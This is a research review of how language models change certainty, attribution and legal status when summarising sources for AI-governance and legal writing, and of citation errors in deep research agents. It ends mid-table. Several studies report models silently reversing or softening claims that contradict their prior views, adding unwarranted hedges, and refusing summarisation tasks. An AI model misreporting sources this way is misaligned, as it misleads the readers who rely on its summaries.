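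Government texts are also often rewritten several times, from study to press release to briefing to talking points. Belem and colleagues imitated such a chain by having each model paraphrase its own output five times. With scientific sentences, most of the distortion in certainty occurred in the first pass. With radiology sentences it accumulated, and Claude Haiku had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one pass and 40% after five. Decreases in certainty stayed flat. The radiology sentences contained about three times as many epistemic markers per hundred words, so the models had more of them to change. That may explain the difference, though Belem and colleagues don't claim to have shown it. A carefully hedged legal opinion might change more like the radiology sentences than the scientific ones, but that is a guess.

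*Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared medical notes drafted by AI in ordinary use with the versions clinicians approved. In the passages they replaced, clinicians removed 6,990 hedges and added 10,381. This suggests that they found the drafts too confident, though some of the added hedges probably reflect information about patients that the clinicians had and the drafting system didn't.

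### When an opinion loses its owner

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) ran the test closest to policy work in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*. They assembled 300 documents on the legal and political fight over banning TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. They then put five questions to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user uploads and cites them. The questions ranged from a broad request for the dominant arguments for a ban to a narrow request for those arguments point by point from one Supreme Court case, with page numbers. The researchers used sets of 10, 100 and 300 documents and collected 40 responses.

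Twelve of the 40 responses (30%) contained at least one error. Invented names and wrong numbers were rare. In most cases the tools went beyond the documents in one of two ways. They described a document's purpose or audience without any basis, for example by calling a filing "intended for legal practitioners". They also turned one person's stated opinion into a plain statement of fact, which Hagar and colleagues call *attribution drift*. For example, a senator's opinion about TikTok's dangers, given at a hearing, became an uncontested statement. Sometimes a tool indicated that a claim was an opinion, with a phrase like "is seen as", but did not specify whose opinion it was.

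In one of the worst errors, ChatGPT presented a possible TikTok ban as American lawmakers' response to a Chinese policy that the document it cited did not mention. A reader who knew only a little about the subject would have no reason to doubt the claim.

The study describes the kinds of error well but estimates their frequency poorly. One author did all the annotation, so there is no measure of agreement between annotators. Errors appeared in 12 of 40 responses, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 18% to 45%. NotebookLM erred in 2 of 15 responses and the other two tools in 10 of 25 combined. If all three were equally reliable, a gap that large would still occur by chance about 15% of the time. The paper's recommendation to choose tools that enforce citation is sensible, but it is based on few responses.

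The paper also appears to have swapped two counts. It lists 4 faulty responses out of 10 for Gemini and 6 out of 15 for ChatGPT, but ChatGPT was the tool with only 10 responses, because it accepted no more than 100 documents. The paper's other figures confirm the swap. Gemini averaged 4 errors per faulty response, NotebookLM 3 and ChatGPT 1.5. With the counts reversed, these averages give 36 errors in total, and the 5 that the paper classes as "alarming" are 14% of them, as it states. The share of faulty responses is 40% for both Gemini and ChatGPT either way.

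*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) was a much larger study, run by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers to news questions from four assistants. They found significant problems in separating opinion from fact or in attributing opinions in 6% of responses, and the four assistants differed little. For example, when asked what NATO does, Microsoft's Copilot stated as fact that membership provides "the best security guarantees in modern history", but its source was an interview with a politician, Alexandr Vondra.

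The 6% and the 30% measure different things. Hagar and colleagues counted any error, while the broadcasters' figure counts only significant cases of one kind of problem. Many of the news questions also had short factual answers, such as where the 2026 World Cup would take place, so there were few opinions to misattribute. A brief on a contested bill consists almost entirely of opinions, so its error rate could well be higher than 6%.

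Gemini also attributed an opinion to the wrong source. Asked about the Los Angeles fires, it wrote that CBC News "emphasizes" the role of climate change. CBC's evaluators could not find such statements from the broadcaster apart from what experts had said in interviews. A policy brief that credits a newspaper with a lobbyist's view makes the same mistake, and naming a source makes the mistake harder to spot.

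### Findings that lose their sample

A finding can also become too strong when a summary broadens its scope, even if every hedge is kept. "The treatment helped the 60 patients in the trial" and "The treatment helps patients" sound equally confident, but the second extends the claim to patients outside the trial. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they summarised. Three of the models, including ChatGPT-4o, produced claims broader than the source in 26–73% of cases, and most models overgeneralised even when the prompt asked for accuracy. Developers have since replaced these models, although the newer models in the test tended to do worse than the older ones.

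According to the abstract, the models' summaries were "nearly five times more likely" than human-written ones to contain broad generalisations. This is based on an odds ratio of 4.85, which compares odds rather than rates. Suppose people overgeneralised in 20% of their summaries. Their odds would be 0.25, the models' odds about 1.21, and the models' rate about 55%, which is less than three times as high. The ratio of rates comes close to five only if people rarely overgeneralise, so a policy brief that copies the abstract's wording could overstate the result.

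Sentences like "statins reduce cardiovascular events" are *generics*, which describe a whole category without a word like "some" or "most". *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) examined how 432 people and two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, rated 18 research conclusions in different wordings. Compared with laypeople, psychologists and biomedical researchers read the generic versions more narrowly, while both models rated them as broader and more credible.

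The researchers also asked how best to report a statistically significant result of medium size. Only 6% of the people chose the bare generic ("XYZ is an effective treatment"), and 64% chose "This study suggests that". ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic 52% of the time. One of its explanations was that hedging "can dilute the message" for non-experts. DeepSeek, however, answered much as people did. These are survey answers, not samples of the models' writing, but they fit the summaries in the earlier study.

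A model may also start from a source that already overstates its finding. Many papers are behind paywalls, and a model that can read only the abstract will state the finding as strongly as the abstract does. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had an open model rate how strongly some 14,000 articles in eight journals claimed their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. In six journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion, while in the humanities and social science journals its strength differed little between sections.

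That exception is good news for governance writing, which draws heavily on social science. But briefs on AI also cite technical papers, and the journal *Electronics* was among the six. Thelwall used one model's ratings with no human check, reasonably arguing that the question was how a model would read the claims. All eight journals came from one publisher.

### Doubt that the source does not contain

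Adding doubt to a claim can misstate the source as badly as adding confidence. A summary that changes "The governor signed the Act" to "The governor reportedly signed the Act" would lead a compliance officer to look for a dispute that does not exist.

Models turn tentative or attributed claims into plain facts when a source contradicts what they learned in training. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), Zahraei, Singh and colleagues wrote 940 pairs of short documents in the style of institutional reports. The documents in each pair were identical except for the central claim, which agreed with the model's own view in one and contradicted it in the other. The models were asked only to summarise what each document claimed. Every model was less faithful to the contradicting version, by 4 to 32 percentage points. The gap was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reported as written nearly all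 of the claims that agreed with its view but only 66.7% of those that contradicted it.

Some summaries weakened "confirmed" to "claims" or "alleges", others added "falsely", and some reversed the claim without telling the reader. Claude Sonnet often refused the task, which at least shows the user that something is wrong. Summaries of 328 real posts containing health misinformation almost never reversed the claim. Their main fault was softening it, perhaps because informal posts assert things less forcefully.

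For policy work, the most encouraging result is that every model faithfully reported at least 86.6% of historical, political and similarly open claims when asked for a summary. Models seem to misreport claims only when they have a firm prior view, so a model will probably report both sides of an argument about limiting the speed of AI development. The danger is with facts that contradict its training, such as a statute passed after the training data ends. It might soften these in the same way, although Zahraei and colleagues did not test statutes.

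Asking a model to check a text can also make it hedge. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 77 paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT existed and asked for revisions that would hold up under peer review. GPT-6-astra softened 38% of the original claims and retracted another 7.9%, writing that the claim did not hold or that nobody had shown it. Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12% and retracted 0.4%. When asked only to polish the paragraph, no model added unsupported qualifications.

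Two doctoral students checked some of GPT-6-astra's changes against the full papers. They agreed that 18 were retractions, and both judged 13 of those warranted and one unnecessary. They also examined 60 added qualifications from three models, and both judged 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. Liao and colleagues found that AI reviewers scored the rewrites lower after another model removed the qualifications, although the removal shortened the text too. Training a model on such scores could teach it to hedge even when a claim doesn't need it.

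Other hedges reflect no uncertainty. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, distinguishes genuine markers of doubt, which tie a claim to some evidence, from "performed hesitancy", which only sounds cautious. Essays by four models, some of them on technology policy, contained 0.114 performed markers per sentence, twice the human rate. The models' use of genuine markers fell between that of expert and non-expert human writers. The models also left 24% of their essays unresolved, with phrases like "remains an open question", compared with 2.7% for the experts.

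A language model did the labelling, and nobody checked its labels against those of human coders. The prompt also told the models to engage honestly with uncertainty, which the human authors were never told to do. Bakhshi thinks this instruction made the models look less hesitant than they usually are, but it could just as easily have caused some of their hesitancy.

Models can add hedges even to exact figures. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), a model that rewrote scientific claims often changed figures like "30%" to "roughly 30%". In a compliance note, changing a 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident to "roughly 72 hours" would be a serious error.

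### Both faults in one model

The larger models that Belem and colleagues tested do not divide into some that exaggerate and others that hedge, which makes it harder for a user to learn to correct for each. The table gives the share of sentences in which each model raised or lowered the certainty of the original. The "lowered" figures are the total distortion minus the upward part.

| Model | News: raised | News: lowered | Radiology: raised | Radiology: lowered |
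|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 26.7% | 11.4% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

GPT-5.4 mostly weakened scientific findings when it rewrote them as news and mostly strengthened radiologists' observations when it paraphrased them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the opposite in each task. All four models made both kinds of error in both tasks. The wording of the request also matters. GPT-6-astra behaved differently when the request used "polish" than when it used "hold up under peer review".

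A single document could therefore contain both faults. A model might drop "Amodei has proposed that" from one sentence and put "reportedly" in front of a signed statute in the next. A reader who judges by the overall tone could not tell which claim was overstated and which was understated. An average can also hide the problem, since a model that overstates the certainty of a fifth of its claims and understates that of another fifth has no bias on balance but still misstates two in five.

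### What prompts and settings change

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to preserve the certainty of the original. Belem and colleagues added three instructions to their prompts, one after another: keep the meaning, add no unsupported content, and do not change the certainty. With all three in place, average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases of scientific findings and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news rewriting. Only the instruction about certainty reduced the tilt towards overstatement, roughly balancing increases and decreases in certainty. About 40% of the rewrites were still distorted, so the instruction corrected the average tilt much better than it corrected individual sentences.

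Distortion rose by 9–20% across the models under *greedy decoding*, a setting many users would expect to be safer. With this setting, a model always takes the likeliest next word, whereas it normally picks partly at random from the likely candidates. The rise came mostly from increases in certainty, plausibly because the likeliest wording of a finding is often the plain assertion. Larger models did not solve the problem. Claude's distortion in news rewriting fell from 74.8% for Haiku to 55.7% for Opus 4.7, but GPT-5.4 was no better than its smallest version.

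Telling a model to report a source faithfully can make it less faithful. Zahraei and colleagues gave 15 models this instruction and told them to add no knowledge, opinion or judgment of their own. Faithfulness usually improved, with a median gain of 8.8 points, but it fell for five models. One of these, Gemma 3 (12B), had often reported the disputed claim accurately and then added a separate disclaimer. The instruction banned the disclaimer, and the model's faithfulness dropped by 26.3 points on the most sensitive topics. Giving the model a separate place for its objections would probably work better, just as intelligence analysts keep their judgments apart from the underlying information.

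Liao and colleagues found that GPT-6-astra added far more unsupported qualifications when asked to make each claim as strong as the evidence warrants than when asked only to polish the text. It had been given only the paragraph, not the evidence. An editor who wants claims checked should at least supply the sources. Even that may not be enough, because GPT-6-astra still hedged more than the other models when it wrote from a sheet listing all of a paper's results.

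In one case, retraining reduced the gap more than prompting did. Zahraei and colleagues rebuilt the examples that teach a model to prefer one answer over another, so that faithful summaries of disagreeable sources counted as better. This cut the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

### From radiology to statutes

The evidence on attribution applies most directly to governance drafting. Hagar and colleagues used court filings and news about a federal law, and their questions resembled those a legislative aide might ask. Their rates were imprecise and are now out of date, since the tools were tested in the summer of 2025. The pattern is more believable than the rates because the much larger BBC and EBU study found the same fault in all four assistants.

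The results on research findings should also apply when a brief summarises studies, because the task is nearly the same. The most relevant figure is for summaries of abstracts, where all five models leaned towards overstatement. I expect results for briefs written for busy readers to be closer to those for news rewriting than to those for careful paraphrase, but nobody has measured this.

The sentence-level results are much less informative about statements of law. Belem and colleagues tested no legal text, which they name as a gap. Legal language is harder to test partly because it uses words like "may" for purposes other than expressing doubt. In "The Attorney General may bring a civil action", "may" grants a power. Changing it to "will" makes the sentence a prediction, while "must" states a duty that the law does not impose. An evaluator that looks only for differences in certainty could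 miss both errors, or could flag them without showing that the legal meaning had changed.

The same scale also does not distinguish a change in legal status from a change in the strength of the evidence. "The law requires audits" sounds firmer than "The bill would require audits", just as "Audits reduce incidents" sounds firmer than "Audits may reduce incidents".

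## Can models tell law in force from bills, repealed rules and guidance?

Whether "the law requires audits" is true depends on the place and date. To check it, a reader needs the rule's *legal status*, meaning where it stands between proposal and repeal and whether it binds anyone. Models are poor at supplying this from memory. They do much better when given a correct, dated record, but their accuracy then comes mostly from the record.

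### The stages of a rule, and whether it binds

| Stage | What has happened | Wording that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Someone has introduced a text | "The bill would require…" |
| Passed | The legislature has approved it | "The legislature has passed a bill that would…" |
| Signed | The governor or president has signed it | "The state has enacted a law that will…" |
| In force | The text has become part of the law | "The Act is in force, and from 2027 it will require…" |
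| Applicable | The duties now govern what people do | "Developers must…" |
| Amended | A later act has changed the wording or the dates | "As amended in 2026, the Act…" |
| Suspended | A court or legislature has paused the rule | "A court has blocked the duty to…" |
| Repealed | A later act has ended the rule | "Until 2026, the law required…" |

These stages can overlap or happen out of order. New York amended its RAISE Act before the Act took effect, and a suspended rule can later apply again. It is also easy to confuse a law being in force with its being applicable, because "takes effect" can mean either. De Martim notes in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) that the European Legislation Identifier, a standard for describing laws in machine-readable form, stores a separate date for each.

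Whether an instrument is binding is separate from whether it is current. A regulator's FAQ page can be official, current and accurate without imposing any duty. A dissenting judge's opinion is a real legal text but never binds anyone, and a trial court's ruling binds far fewer people than a supreme court's. Guidance still matters to a compliance officer because it shows how the regulator reads the law, but "must" is the wrong verb for it. A complete label therefore needs two entries, such as "current, non-binding" or "binding, not yet applicable".

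### One duty, five correct labels

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. The Act was a proposal in 2021 and appeared in the EU's Official Journal in July 2024. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) reports that the European Parliament adopted an amending law in June 2026 that mostly postponed deadlines. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the law delayed the duties for the eight categories of stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, but did not change the duties themselves, including human oversight.

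| Date | Correct label for the oversight duty |
|---|---|
| Late July 2024 | Published, not yet in force |
| December 2025 | In force; applies from August 2, 2026 |
| June 2026, just after the Parliament's vote | In force; applies from August 2, 2026, unless the pending amendment postpones it |
| December 5, 2026 | In force; applies from December 2, 2027 |
| December 3, 2027 | Applicable, unless lawmakers have moved the date again |

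A 2025 briefing that gave the start date as August 2026 was right when it was written but is wrong now, although the wording of the duty has not changed. A single label for the whole Act would not help either, because legal status depends on the provision and the date. Mills reports that the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system was not postponed and has applied since August 2, 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, describes the Act as applying in part, with full effect in 2028.

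### Why the wording does not carry the status

De Martim, who works at Brazil's Federal Senate, explains this with a distinction from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Primary rules tell people what to do, and secondary rules are about the primary ones. Secondary rules include *rules of change*, which set out how a rule can be made, altered or repealed, and *rules of recognition*, which set out what counts as valid law. A sentence in a statute is a primary rule. Its validity depends on whether the right body (the legislature, the governor or a court) performed the right act, and the sentence itself cannot contain that fact.

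De Martim argues that only acts the legal system itself recognises can change the law: "The corpus is evidence; the rule of recognition is what confers validity." So a rule is in force on a given date if a recognised act had brought it into force by then and no later recognised act had suspended, replaced or ended it. Newspaper coverage, popularity and frequency on the web do not affect whether a rule is in force, but a language model learns from exactly those things, and an ordinary search system ranks passages by how closely their meaning resembles the question.

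One of the paper's examples is a question about whether Brazil's constitution protected a right to housing in 1999. It did not, because an amendment added that right in 2000. The relevant article is nearly identical before and after the amendment, so a similarity search cannot reliably choose the right version. Laws that amend others make this harder because they usually contain only the new words, and the reader has to work out the combined text.

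The law can even change while its wording stays the same. Brazil's constitution has contained the same clause on the presumption of innocence since 1988. In 1991 the courts held that it allowed prison after a failed first appeal. They reversed that in 2009, returned to the 1991 position in 2016, and reversed it again in 2019. A model that quoted the clause perfectly could still be wrong about the law in some of those periods if it didn't know the rulings.

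The argument suits legal systems that keep formal records of their acts, and de Martim limits it to them. It concerns design, and no comparison of working systems supports it. It can also be overstated, because texts often contain clues to their status, such as a start date or an expiry clause. A later act can override these clues, as happened to the RAISE Act's first start date, so they are not conclusive.

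### A benchmark on how EU laws affect each other

Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, tested whether models understand what one law does to another. They took 880 pairs of documents, dating from 1953 to 2025, from EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database. EUR-Lex records how the documents in each pair relate, and the benchmark uses seven of these relations:

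- one act *repeals* another, in whole or in part;
- it *implicitly repeals* the other, by superseding it without express words;
- it *renders* the other *obsolete*;
- it *extends* the other's *validity* past its expiry date;
- it *extends* the other's *application*;
- it *completes* the other with supplementary provisions;
- it *corrects* an error in the other.

A model wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions from these pairs, 161 for each relation, with four options each. Seven models answered them under three conditions: from memory, with both genuine texts, and with texts that another model had altered to point towards a wrong answer. The alterations shifted dates, widened or narrowed a rule's scope, changed which act took priority, or added distracting material. The instructions included a warning that details might be incomplete or misleading. The last column gives results for the same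 test on questions from medical licensing exams.

| Model | From memory | Genuine texts | Altered texts | Altered texts, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 43.7% | 79.8% | 17.7% | 11.0% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% | 18.9% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% | 11.9% |
| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4% | 87.3% | 19.5% | 13.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% | 51.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% | 54.8% |
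| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% | 18.8% |

Given the genuine texts, the better models worked out the legal effect nearly every time. Express repeal was the hardest relation, or tied for hardest, for five of the seven models, perhaps because a repeal is often partial. In one question, a 1983 fisheries regulation replaced the catch rules for saithe but left those for herring in place. The altered version added the word "UNIFORM" to the title, added a clause applying the regulation to all voyages, and moved the herring provisions elsewhere.

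On the altered texts, six of the seven models scored below 25%, the score expected from guessing, because they followed the texts to the wrong answer. Gemini got only 4.7% of the implicit-repeal questions right, compared with 98.8% when it had the genuine texts. Molfetta and colleagues call this citation sycophancy, meaning too much deference to anything that looks like legal authority.

That may be a little harsh on the models. A reader who receives a forged regulation, with no other copy to compare, can hardly detect the forgery by reading carefully, and an answer that follows the forged text is in one sense a correct reading. The result does support de Martim's point, because nothing in an official-looking text shows a model that the text is not the law. An outdated copy of a statute on a law firm's website would be at least as convincing, because the whole text was once in force.

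Two of the paper's broader conclusions look weaker. It presents the problem as worse in law than in medicine, but four of the seven models scored lower on the altered medical texts, and most of the contrast comes from the two GPT-OSS models. It also reports that larger models defer more, but the larger Qwen model did slightly better than the smaller one, and the two GPT-OSS models were level. All seven models are now well behind the best available. Nobody with legal training checked the questions, though three other models audited a sample of 100.

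### Do LLM judges notice an outdated citation?

A developer might hope to catch status errors by having a second model review each answer. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this in a field where the record is exact. The Internet Engineering Task Force publishes technical standards, called RFCs, and its editor keeps an index of which RFC has replaced which. They drew 48 replacements from the index and wrote four answers around each, all to the question of which document specified a given topic on a given date:

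- a *fault*, which cites the old RFC after its replacement;
- a *control*, which cites the new RFC;
- a *date control*, which cites the old RFC on a date before its replacement, and so is correct;
- a *decoy*, which cites a different old RFC that a newer one has updated but not replaced, and so is also correct.

The judge saw the question, the answer, and the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, minus any sentence in the abstracts that mentioned the replacement. In one condition it saw nothing else. In another it also saw a status line from the correct index, such as "in force". In a third, the researchers deleted half the replacements from the index, so the status line wrongly showed those old RFCs as in force. For comparison, a plain lookup with no language model flagged whatever the index listed as replaced. A fault counted as caught only if the judge gave replacement as the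 reason.

| Judge | Texts only: faults caught / decoys flagged | With correct index | With half the index missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 / 6 | 48 / 0 | 25 / 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46 / 8 | 48 / 0 | 33 / 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 9 | 48 / 4 | 33 / 4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 31 / 6 | 47 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Lookup, no model | – | 48 / 0 | 24 / 0 |

All figures are out of 48. With the correct index, the judges performed the same as the lookup. With the damaged index, which is the more realistic case, Gemini caught one more fault than the lookup and Gemma caught one fewer.

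The 24 faults whose entries the researchers had deleted show what went wrong. They presented the same damaged line in four ways.

| Judge | Texts only | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Headed as an unverified note | With a warning that the index is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
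| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge caught fewer outdated citations with the damaged index than with no index, usually passing the answer without comment. A second random deletion gave the same result. Even the truthful wording "no replacement recorded" restored few of the catches. A warning restored them for three judges, but also brought back their false alarms on decoys. Shah and colleagues interpret this as the judges switching from trusting the index to trusting the texts, rather than weighing one against the other. When the judges were allowed to report a conflict between the index and the texts, Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 faults and the others rarely or never did.

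The judges also seem to have relied on similar titles. They flagged decoys only when the two titles were nearly identical, and when a replacement had a different title, Gemma caught 2 of 15 and Claude 7 of 15. In law, an amending act may not resemble the act it changes. The test also covers only the replacement of whole documents, whereas the EU's postponement changed some dates in an Act and left the rest in place. These results could easily overstate how well a model would judge legal texts.

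The date controls matter for anyone repeating the exercise because they show whether a model is detecting faults or just flagging old documents. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B, an older open model, flagged old documents in general. It caught 42 of 48 faults, but it also flagged 43 of 48 citations of the same documents at earlier dates, when the citations were correct.

Shah and colleagues first built the test from 111 real Indian regulatory instruments on rooftop solar panels. They added information in steps: the old clause alone, then its source details, the current clause, the text of the amending instrument, and finally a status line from a registry of amendments. As before, the registry lookup used no model. The table shows the three most informative conditions, each with 42 faults and 42 answers marked correct in the answer key.

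| Reviewer | Both clauses: caught / correct answers flagged | Both clauses and status line |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 13 / 18 | 32 / 10 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 9 / 20 | 25 / 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34 / 40 | 35 / 37 |
| Lookup, no model | – | 31 / 5 |

The false-alarm figures in this table are unreliable. AI tools helped build the answer key, and people who checked a sample of its "correct" answers agreed with only 57%. Most of the rest were incomplete or cited the wrong clause, so a judge that flagged them may have been right. Shah and colleagues base none of their conclusions on this part, but it suggests that the task is much harder when nobody has kept an official record.

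### A real source that does not support the claim

*Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) proposes defining legal hallucination as a failure of *warrant*, the relation between a claim, the authority offered for it and the legal context. A source warrants a claim if it exists, supports the claim, applies in the relevant jurisdiction and circumstances, is current on the relevant date, and has the legal standing the answer gives it. Under this definition, an outdated citation is one kind of legal hallucination.

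Suppose someone has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. They have 60, because a federal agency is a party. An answer that says yes and cites the federal rule on 30-day appeals is wrong, since the 60-day limit is in a neighbouring paragraph. A checker that looked only for invented or irrelevant citations would still pass it, because the cited rule is real and on the right topic.

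The paper lists eight ways warrant can fail. The source may not exist, may not support the claim, may have less authority than the answer implies, or may be out of date or from the wrong jurisdiction. The answer may also ignore the stage a case has reached, accept a false assumption in the question, or sound confident where the law or facts are unclear. In governance writing, a sentence such as "Developers must accept embedded evaluators", citing Amodei's essay, would fail on authority because an essay cannot create a duty.

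Taranukhin and Shwartz tried out their labels on six questions written as stress tests.

| Question | What a good answer has to notice |
|---|---|
| Is the deadline 30 days to appeal against a federal agency? | The deadline is 60 days |
| Is it 30 days against a private company? | Here the 30-day rule does apply |
| Why did Justice Ginsburg dissent in the same-sex marriage case? | Ginsburg joined the majority |
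| Does the *Casey* test still control abortion restrictions in 2026? | The Supreme Court has overruled *Casey* |
| Is a bankruptcy appeal deadline jurisdictional, so that a late appeal must fail? | The cited rule sets the deadline but does not settle this |
| How many days does a tenant have to file a claim over broken heating? | It depends on the location, which the tenant has not given |

For each question they wrote three answers by hand: one that applied the default rule, one that refused to help, and one that gave only what the sources supported. From these 18 answers they extracted 42 pairs of a claim and the authority behind it. By their labels, all 18 answers passed the checks for sources that exist and sources on the right topic, but only 13 passed for full warrant, and only 7 were suitable responses overall. All six refusals passed the warrant check because they claimed almost nothing,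 but failed on usefulness. A score for warrant alone would therefore reward a model for refusing.

A sample this small can show that the labels differ from one another. One answer with a real, relevant source and no warrant is enough to prove that checking for existence and topic is not sufficient. The sample cannot show how often models make this mistake, because no model wrote the answers, and the researchers wrote the five failing answers to fail. It also doesn't show that other people would assign the same labels, which is a real concern for claims about unsettled law. Taranukhin and Shwartz acknowledge these limits and say their proposal would matter less if scores for warrant rarely changed the verdict on real systems. They estimate that a first proper benchmark of 250 questions would take 125 to 250 hours of expert time.

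### Model or register?

The strongest evidence for taking a law's status from a register comes from French tax law. In *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026) collected 32,436 versions of tax-code articles from the official French database. Each version has a start date, an end date and a status (in force, modified, repealed or due to take effect later). They asked eleven models 209 questions about the law on particular dates. Such questions are difficult because an article can keep its number while its content changes. The standard rate of corporate tax, for example, fell from 33⅓% in 2018 to 25% in 2022 through four annual cuts, all in the same numbered article.

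The models averaged 3.0% from memory, 2.7% when they could search only the current texts, and 98.3% when the search picked out the version for the date in question. The two low figures exaggerate the problem, because the researchers kept only questions that every model had already failed, and the current text doesn't contain the answers to nearly all of them. The high figure is more informative because it shows that the models could read the right version well once a dated index had found it.

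Models should therefore take a rule's status from a dated register, official where possible, and read the text that the register identifies. In the Indian study, an AI pipeline extracted the registry, and 5 of the 34 randomly chosen links that people checked recorded changes that had never happened. Shah and colleagues also cite Prior and colleagues (2025), in whose work models applying amendments to statutes got the text exactly right half the time for a single amendment and 21% of the time for a chain of them.

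Official registers also lag, so a model is still useful as a second check, preferably without seeing the status the register gives. If the lookup in the RFC test had handled the index entries that survived, and a model had judged the remaining texts without a status line, the two together would have caught 47 of 48 faults with Gemini or GPT-5.5, 41 with Claude and 37 with Gemma. Gemma caught only 29 when it was shown the damaged index with a warning. Someone would still have to check the false alarms, which came to between 6 and 9 of the 48 decoys.

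A label in a brief could read "in force, applies from December 2, 2027; EUR-Lex, checked December 5, 2026". Readers can use the date of the check to decide when to look again. Some matters have no register entry. For example, whether a law has been implicitly repealed may be a matter of legal argument until a court or legislature recognises the repeal, and de Martim recommends that a system flag such cases for a person rather than settle them silently. Similarly, whether a guidance document is binding depends on who issued it and under what power. A model can find the clause that grants the power, but its reading of that clause is still an inference.

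## Can models separate what a source says from what they inferred?

A link after a sentence shows which source the writer used, but not whether the statement is in the source or the writer inferred it. This matters most for *deep research agents*, language model systems that search many sources and write a long cited report. The part of the agent that writes the final text often works from notes instead of the sources.

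### From search to draft

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts that such systems share. Each part has its own task and is either a language model or a tool that uses one.

1. A planner, or the main model itself, divides the user's question into smaller tasks.
2. A *searcher* finds web pages and reduces them to word-for-word snippets or short summaries.
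3. A *researcher* turns the searcher's output into notes with citations.
4. An *orchestrator*, the main model, assembles the notes into a report and edits it.

A snippet can be traced to its source because all its words come from one page. The source first becomes unclear in the notes, where the researcher merges several pages into new sentences and may add its own conclusion. The orchestrator then receives a sentence and a link, but nothing shows which words came from the page. It may merge the sentence with others or drop the link.

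In a made-up example, a user asks whether New York or the European Union will regulate advanced AI first, and the agent finds two accurate sources. New York's code page gives January 1, 2027 as the start date of the RAISE Act. Mills's article on the EU's AI Act gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for the duties on stand-alone high-risk systems.

| Stage | Text | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Snippets | The two dates | One page each |
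| Notes | New York's Act starts eleven months before the EU's postponed high-risk duties. | Both pages and a subtraction |
| Draft | New York will regulate advanced AI almost a year before the EU does. | Neither page |

Neither source compares the two laws, so the sentence in the notes is an inference, though a safe one. The sentence in the draft is false, because the EU's duty to disclose AI systems to users, which Mills also covers, has applied since August 2026. Yet both links in the draft would lead to real, current pages on the right topic. A marked version would keep the steps apart:

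> New York's code gives January 1, 2027 as the start date of the state's Act. Mills gives December 2, 2027 for the EU's duties on stand-alone high-risk systems. I infer from these dates that New York's duties will begin eleven months before those EU duties.

Some agents add a reviewer that criticises the draft. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reviewer often sees the same notes as the writer. It can check the report against those notes, but it can't detect errors in them.

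### Which part makes the mistakes

Hirsch and colleagues tested three open-source agents, Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, which held the top three places on an open-source leaderboard. They ran each on 20 research questions and sampled up to ten sentences per question from each part. An LLM judge, GPT-5 mini, then compared each sentence with the material that part had received, and could find four kinds of mistake:

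- *hallucination*: the material does not fully support the sentence;
- *uncited input reliance*: the material supports the sentence, but only with the help of text that had no citation;
- *uncited output*: the material has citations, but the sentence has none;
- *insufficient citations*: the sentence cites only some of the sources it needs.

In one case of insufficient citations, a researcher wrote that the accounting firm PwC US would invest $1 billion in AI over three years, and that this was roughly 0.5% of annual fee income. The cited press release gives the $1 billion but not the percentage, which came from a LinkedIn post and another PwC article. A reader can't tell from the press release whether the percentage refers to the whole $1 billion, which would imply annual income of $200 billion, or to one year's share, which would imply about $67 billion.

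The table shows the share of sampled sentences with a mistake.

| Part | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
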